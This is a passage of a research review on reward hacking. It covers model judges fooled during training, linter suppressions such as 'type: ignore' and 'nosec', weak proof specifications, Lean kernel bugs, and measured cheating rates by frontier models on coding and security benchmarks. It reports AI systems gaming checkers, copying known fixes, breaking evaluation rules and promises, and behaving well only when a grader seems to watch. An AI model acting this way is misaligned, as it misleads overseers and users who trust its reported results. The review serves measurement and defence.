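Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right leaves little room for inflation. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Even in the exposed setting, inflation appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma generator.

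Selection alone can produce the same inflation. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked one. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 points. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge couldn't tell good programs from bad ones for the same problem, so giving it more to choose from mainly helped it find programs it would pass.

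The judge could solve 93% of the mathematics problems by itself, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its errors. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging still left a false-positive rate of 71.9%, but requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut the rate to 1.2%. Seeing a proposed solution had apparently biased its own working towards the same result.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When Zhou used such a judge as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers throughout training. The method needs a judge that can do the task and an answer that a program can compare exactly. On the coding problems, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions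 were wrong.

### How quickly training fools a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, timed the process on the same kind of problem. The judges saw no reference answer and stayed fixed during training. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that 80% of correct answers passed at the start, and called a judge half fooled once its false-positive rate had covered half the distance from its starting value to 100%. These are the results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters, which began with an accuracy of 33% on new problems:

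| Judge | False-positive rate at start | Steps until half fooled | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 19 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 19 | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 26 | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 25 | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28% | 44 | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 192 | 47% | 33% |

The 192 is an estimate, because three of the four runs with that judge ended before it was half fooled.

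Each step used 64 answers, so the weakest judges were half fooled after about 1,200 answers. Zhang's models produced more than five times as many with no measurable increase in exploitation of their weak test suites. The tasks and models differ, but a fluent wrong solution works on almost any problem, unlike the bugs in Zhang's experiment. The Qwen 7B judge accepted one answer that was correct up to its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

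At a false-positive rate of 99%, a correct answer is at most 1.01 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Even for the best judge, this ratio fell from about 5 to at most 2.1.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end. Judge size was a poor substitute for this ability, as the two 7B judges show. Wang also tested whether the speed depends on how much stronger the judge is than the generator. Two planned comparisons went against that idea, but 12 combinations of judge and generator were too few to settle the question.

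As a control, Wang used the true answers as the reward. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator by 5.4 points, more than training with any judge did. The smaller generator's accuracy held steady with no clear gain, so the judges can explain its fall to 2% or 9%, but not its failure to improve.

### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

As with test suites, a better generator can make a judge less useful even if the generator wasn't trained against that judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, again without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong,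 so the gap is not due only to stronger models failing on harder questions.

Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can spot without solving the problem. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Using a stronger judge helped less than expected. On answers from strong generators, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model.

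Wang's data show the same tendency on a smaller scale. Wang paired four judges with both generators, and before any training, all four accepted more wrong answers from the larger generator.

A stronger generator doesn't necessarily exploit a grader faster once training starts. The generator's size made little difference in the experiments by Gao and colleagues or Mahmoud and colleagues, although both covered a narrow range of sizes.

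### Which of a grader's errors spread

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which errors carry over to questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Models earned 1 point for an answer that a grader judged correct, half a point for "I don't know" and 0 for an answer it judged wrong.

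When a grader's mistakes were tied to individual answers, their effect did not carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for the model to learn. After the model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

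A grader's mistakes about a whole category can spread to questions the model never trained on. Among 750 training questions, one grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the Llama model trained with this grader refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before. It hadn't forgotten them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals looked the same as under an equally strict grader without this bias, so the usual monitoring would have missed the problem.

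Preferences about form spread too. A grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a larger and stranger example from a released product, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much later, the company noticed that two-thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, though these made up only 2.5% of all responses. Goblins were nearly 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

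One of OpenAI's training rewards was meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task, though nobody had asked for creatures. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions of these creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

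OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it also mentioned goblins unusually often.

The mentions of goblins did little harm, and people noticed them partly because the word is rare in ordinary answers. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for similar habits, it also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

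## Linters, static analysers and proof checkers as rewards

Linters, static analysers and proof checkers, unlike model graders, apply fixed rules that anyone can look up. But a generator can still learn to satisfy those rules without doing the task.

### What a clean report certifies

A type checker works out what kind of value each part of a program handles and reports operations that don't fit, such as dividing text by a number. A security analyser may trace how data moves through a program. To find SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an input field, it looks for paths by which user input can reach the database without being made safe. Simpler tools look for risky patterns in the code. For example, Bandit, a security linter for Python, flags calls to "eval", which runs text as code.

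An analyser is sound for a type of fault if it never misses one. A clean report from a sound analyser covers every possible input, which a test suite can rarely do, but it rules out only that type of fault.

A model can also easily get a clean report without fixing its code. The comment "type: ignore" makes MyPy, a type checker for Python, skip a line, and "nosec" does the same for Bandit. Declaring a value's type as "Any" turns off most of MyPy's checks on it. Deleting the code that causes a warning also removes the warning, so an empty function can pass without warnings.

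Suppressing warnings with comments, using the "Any" type and deleting functionality work on almost any task, as did the shortcuts that spread in the experiments with test suites. Developers can strip suppression comments before running the tool and forbid "Any" in its settings. Deleted functionality is harder to catch because that requires checking what the program does.

### Training on static analysis

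Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, saw a model learn to leave the work out. They rewarded it only for code in which their analyser found no faults, and it began to write empty programs and comments. They then added unit tests to the reward:

reward = α × (1 if the analyser finds no faults, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

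With α at 0.5, a function that does nothing can still earn 0.5, while an honest attempt that passes 60% of the tests but triggers one warning earns 0.3. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where every attempt may fail every test. Then only the analyser's results differ, so training depends on those alone. Ouyang and colleagues see an advantage in static analysis because it gives graded feedback on more than whether the tests pass, but this problem is the downside of that feedback.

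Yao and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the analyser as the only reward. These are the results on new programming exercises, where the analyser was based on MyPy:

| Model size (parameters) | No warnings, before and after | Passes the unit tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.8% → 99.8% | 19.7% → 4.4% |
| 3 billion | 14.1% → 93.8% | 49.9% → 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 15.8% → 94.4% | 59.0% → 56.5% |

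The reward did not use the tests, so they independently measured whether the programs worked. The smallest model lost most of its ability to solve the exercises. The larger models lost little, perhaps because they could easily add the type annotations that MyPy required.

After training, a clean report was almost no evidence that a program worked, though it had not been strong evidence before. For the largest model, working programs were 1.5 times as likely as failing ones to get a clean report before training and 1.04 times as likely afterwards. Among the smallest model's programs with clean reports, the share that passed the tests fell from 23% to 4.4%.

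Using only unit tests as the reward caused the opposite problem. On a set of database tasks, the largest model's test pass rate rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share of its programs with no detected injection fault fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. Pasting user input straight into a database query is a simple way to get the right results, and the tests apparently didn't penalise it. With the combined reward, 85.9% of the programs passed the tests and the analyser found no faults in any of them.

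That perfect score comes from the same analyser that supplied the reward, so it can't reveal faults the analyser misses. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) has the same limitation, since it penalises Bandit warnings during training and then measures security with Bandit. Neither study shows how many real vulnerabilities disappeared. To find out, researchers would need a different analyser or people trying to break into the programs.

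### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof checker verifies that every step of a mathematical argument follows the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a program called the kernel checks the proof. Definitions of standard concepts come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems.

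A proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A proof that a sound checker accepts establishes the stated theorem, no matter who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. For a fixed statement, training therefore can't make false passes more common, because there are none. The remaining risk is that the statement may differ from what someone wanted to prove.

For a program, the statement is a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) divides it into a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each one. The theorem to prove is:

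for every input x, if x meets the precondition, then program(x) meets the postcondition

Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the postcondition requires only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the postcondition, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Lean would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the postcondition.

Suppose a proof must show that a sorting program's output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each appearing as often as before. The second condition rules out returning an empty list for an input such as [3, 1, 2], where only [1, 2, 3] meets both conditions. Every list of whole numbers has exactly one such output, so the proof guarantees the right output every time. It doesn't guarantee speed, because a program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one would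 also pass, and a list of ten different numbers has about 3.6 million orders.

A specification is vacuous if no input can meet its precondition, because every program then satisfies it. For a program that finds the second-largest number in a list, a sensible precondition would require at least two distinct numbers, but the proof would then guarantee nothing about what the program does with the list [7].

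### Specifications that are too weak

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which models write programs along with proofs, contains a real case much like the sorting example. The program was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order and added this condition for every number x:

x is in the output if and only if (x is in the input and x appears exactly once in the output)

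The condition looks reasonable, but it also holds when the program leaves a number out, because both sides are then false. A model satisfied it by returning the empty list for every input. The task file included a sample input with the expected output 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, but only as a comment. Running that test would have exposed the error.

The risk grows if the generator also writes the specification, because a weak one is easier to satisfy. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) warns that a tool may then verify a program only against a specification too weak for the original request. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested model-written specifications by having models add assertions (statements that should be true at a given point) to correct programs. The researchers then changed the programs' behaviour and checked whether the assertions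 failed. Many assertions either failed on the correct program or still held on the faulty ones.

One remedy is to test the specification. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes earlier work that turns each test case into a theorem for Lean to prove. For example, an attempt to prove that the duplicate-removing specification rejects an empty output for [3, 1, 2] would fail and reveal the error. But confidence in the specification then depends partly on a limited set of tests, as it did without proofs.

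A proof checker can also accept a proof of the wrong statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" as a guarantee of the main theorem would have been wrong in about 13% of these cases.

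The same post gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a statement false therefore tend to show up as failed proofs, but those that make it easier to prove can go unnoticed. If a developer runs a generator on thousands of statements and keeps the ones the generator proves, the accidentally easy statements are more likely to be kept.

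A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written version. This matters if the goal is to check the written argument, but any valid proof of the right statement is enough to show that the theorem is true.

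### Bugs in the checking software

Soundness also depends on the kernel having no serious bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a generator that learned to exploit the bug could "prove" every statement it received.

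The false proof also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that getting the proof past both kernels took two unrelated bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and only a version from a week earlier accepted the proof, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected it.

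Bugs can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a text-handling function that made Lean display a nonsense proof as checked. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that automated testing of a file-compression library with Lean proofs of correctness found a memory error that a 156-byte file could trigger. The proofs didn't cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs the program, and the fault was there.

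Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that builds it. The developers also made a version in another programming language, because two compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

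It is unclear how strongly training pushes models to exploit these bugs. De Moura warns in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." But con-leche's developer, Joachim Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. A kernel bug may be much harder to find than an editable test file, though that could change as models improve.

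### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, without a paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

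The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent kernels, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes the answer. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definitions.

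These checks were convincing because the statement was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts in Lean and number theory. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it exactly. The generator could try any number of failed arguments, but it couldn't make the problem easier by changing the statement.

The release also includes statements about related functions that weren't already in Mathlib, and these need more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that two would be false without a strict inequality. That release has only about twenty lines to read, whereas Xena counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in another AI-written proof, which classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite groups). Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have checked all the most intricate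 definitions.

### Why most software has no such statement

Some programs have a fairly short definition of correctness. A compiler, for example, should produce a program that behaves like the original, although stating this precisely requires formal definitions of the source and target languages. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) lists compilers, aircraft systems and cloud computing among the uses of formal verification, where mistakes can be serious enough to justify the work.

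*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that ordinary software now needs formal specifications too, because people increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review. It also argues that language models can help write these specifications. But someone still has to decide whether a specification is right, and what most software is meant to do is less settled than the statement of a famous conjecture.

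The requirement that a login system never accept an empty password is easy to state and prove, but a system that locks everyone out satisfies it. The specification must also require that legitimate users can log in, so it must define who is legitimate. The owner may not have decided whether that includes someone with an expired password or someone who has just failed to log in five times, and a proof can't settle either question.

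## Measurements of released models on tests they can game

AI companies seldom publish the checkers they use in training, so outsiders can't compare a released model with a copy trained on better checkers. But they can give the model a test that has an unintended way to pass, and count how often the model uses it. Evaluators usually call this cheating, sometimes even when nobody told the model that the shortcut was not allowed.

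A model that copies the published fix for a bug often produces correct code, which would probably satisfy a user with that bug. But people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a copied fix is poor evidence of that.

### Coding scores with the answers sealed off

The benchmarks SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of real bugs whose fixes are public. In June 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding product, measured how much access to these fixes raises scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditing agent that read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max (the model at its highest effort setting). The agent saw each task and everything the model did, but not whether the tests passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful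 attempts.

The auditor was a model, and Jain gives no error rate for it. Cursor's other measurement doesn't depend on the auditor. The company reran both benchmarks after removing each project's history and blocking internet access, except for software package downloads.

| Model | Score on SWE-bench Pro | Score on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
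| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

Blocking internet access also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, so the drops in score may overstate the cheating. But the older Opus 4.6 scored almost as high with the restrictions as without them, which suggests that they didn't make the tasks much harder.

If the auditor was right, Opus 4.8 Max passed about 55% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks after retrieving the fix (63% of the 87.1% it passed). Sealing off the answers lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Its original score overstated its ability, but by much less than if it had needed the fix every time it retrieved one.

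The inflation differs enough between models to change their ranking. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. When the models can't access the answers, Composer 2.5 drops from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 Max rises from fifteenth to eighth.

Cursor has a commercial interest here, since Jain recommends private benchmarks and Cursor has one. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so it's hard to see the result as advertising. The size of the drops also depends on the set-up. Attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the benchmark from before its developers removed the later project history, which contained some of the fixes.

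### Three estimates for one model

Cursor could close the shortcuts and rerun the tests. An evaluator who discovers the cheating only afterwards has to decide how to count it. In evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) showed how much the result can depend on that decision.

METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

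| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model honestly completes eight of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten day-long tasks, and cheats on the other eight day-long tasks. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls to 50% at a task length between an hour and a day. If cheating counts as success, the model completes all ten of the longest tasks, so the data don't show where its success rate would fall to 50%, and any estimate is an extrapolation.

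Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which was apparently false for most of the fixes that Opus 4.8 Max looked up, while counting it as success assumes that the model always could have. Leaving out the attempts with cheating avoids both assumptions but discards the data from several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

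METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve METR's published summary, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Cheating on security tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, under rules that limit how it may do so. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos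 Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

With 475 attempts per model, chance could move each rate by two or three points, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. The rates are also lower bounds, because the language model AISI used to find cheating may have missed some. They count both failed and successful attempts to cheat, so they don't measure the share of passes that are false.

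AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results they publish. A pass in these evaluations is therefore still some evidence, but only because people check it, and AISI says the checking slows its evaluations. Asking the models about their behaviour can't replace this work, because when AISI did so, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

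*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, counted false passes by 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public set of security puzzles with solutions on the internet. A language model and a program examined every attempt, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Of all passes, 37.1% involved cheating.

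This first round had no rule against searching the web for solutions, so the models may not have broken any instructions. Kouremetis then repeated the tasks with a detailed list of prohibited actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The full paper, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), reports that 20 of the 21 first-round passes on one puzzle were honest, while none of the 10 on another were. Five puzzles in all had no honest passes, so a pass on any of them was no evidence that a model could solve it.

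Telling the models not to cheat also showed which of them could solve a puzzle without the shortcut. On a puzzle called "locktalk", honest solutions rose from five to nine after Kouremetis added a simple instruction, even though one fewer model took part, so some models had evidently been cheating on a puzzle they could solve. On "partial-tenacity", the same instruction produced only one honest solution.

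### Harder problems and other settings

The puzzles with no honest passes fit a pattern from the training experiments, where shortcuts were more common on hard tasks. Gui (2026) found the same pattern in *Coding or Cheating?*, which tested frontier models on unseen coding problems in an environment sealed so that the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. These attempts couldn't succeed, so they didn't inflate the scores, but they suggest that sealing off the answers, as Cursor did, protects a benchmark without removing a model's tendency to look for them.

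A model's record on easy tasks is a poor guide to its behaviour on hard ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, highlights one of Thaman's main results, that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

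The same model can appear to cheat much more on one benchmark than on another. Opus 4.6's score barely fell in Cursor's rerun, but Rogero cites a METR report in which the model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. This may be why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while AISI found no clear trend. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less.

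Whether a model cheats also depends on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of them did if that cheat had been accepted. A low cheating rate for a model working alone might therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in a team.

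### Lower rates in late 2026

Some of the newest models hardly cheat at all on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the tracker in December 2026. It averages results over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

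| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. For Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order at the top could easily change with different scenarios, but chance can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

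Comparing the 0.8% with AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't prove progress at OpenAI, because the tasks and definitions differ. Within the table, where comparisons are safer, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Whether this restores the worth of a pass depends partly on the difficulty of the work. Suppose a model cheats in a share c of its attempts and every cheat passes. In the other attempts it works honestly and succeeds with probability h, and the checker makes no mistakes about honest work. Then:

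share of passes that are honest = (1 − c) × h ÷ (c + (1 − c) × h)

| Chance that honest work succeeds | c = 0.8% | c = 4.1% | c = 62.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.4% | 92.1% | 22.9% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 70.1% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 55.4% | 19.0% | 0.6% |

At the lowest cheating rate in the table, a pass is very reliable on tasks the model can do half the time. On tasks it can do only once in a hundred attempts, nearly half of the passes would still be false. The table overestimates the share of false passes if many attempts to cheat fail. But it underestimates that share on hard tasks if models cheat on them more often, as Gui's results and the Cybench puzzles suggest.

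The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes. A model can write a wrong program that passes the tests without cheating, and none of these measurements would count it. The TESTJACK audit judged at least 7.6% of passing patches wrong on every benchmark it covered. If similar errors remain in GPT-6.2 Astra's work, they matter far more than a cheating rate of 0.8%.

The measured rate of cheating can also fall because models get better at hiding it. AISI, Cursor and Dreadnode all used language models as auditors. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. This removes the judge's errors, but the program detects only the planted shortcuts.

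### Following the user or the grader

The simplest explanation for the low rates is that developers successfully trained their models not to cheat. The private scenarios support this, since the models can't have memorised them. But training with graders that penalise cheating could also produce a model that avoids cheating only when a task looks graded, and both kinds of model would get the same score from Gray Swan.

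Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents from a fictional world where the grader and another party want opposite things. For example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code, while users prefer double ones.
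2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used single quotation marks.

Their measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = log-odds of single quotes when the grader wants them − log-odds when the grader wants double quotes

The log-odds of a rate r is log(r ÷ (1 − r)). A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The documents need to describe conflicting preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Fine-tuning also avoids stating the preference in the task, which a model may recognise as a test. In one example where the researchers did state it, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code in the user's style.

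Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but did less well with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities. The gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

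The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in training, the first did so 87% of the time and the second 9%, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

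An evaluator who tested only the second late copy would have recorded a 9% rate of broken promises and might have judged the model fairly honest. The other late copy came from the same model and differed mainly in what it believed about its grader.

This shows that good behaviour can depend heavily on beliefs about the grader, but not that it does so in GPT-6.2 Astra or Opus 5.5. The o3 versions had no safety training and came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

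METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it, and says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of it. Taken alone, this reasoning would make any result look bad. A low rate is suspicious only alongside other evidence, such as a model behaving differently when its beliefs about the grader change. The o3 experiment offers a way to test newer models for this.

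For the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests, real improvement still seems the more likely explanation. Someone whose work resembles those tests also has less reason to care why the model behaves well. The reason matters more when the context suggests that only an automated check will examine the model's work. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

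### Whether the checkers caused the cheating

Gui thinks models learned to look for answers in training environments that leaked them. That would fit the training experiments, where shortcuts that worked on many tasks spread. But Gui inferred this from finished models and didn't vary their training. AISI also infers that training methods shape cheating, because it found no clear relation between cheating and capability.

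A model could also cheat more for reasons unrelated to a faulty checker. Newer models are better at searching the web and keep trying for longer, and both abilities help with honest work. A model with these abilities might find a published fix even if no reward had favoured copying one. Rogero reports that Thaman's results link reinforcement learning with more reward hacking, but models trained this way may also differ from the others in many ways.

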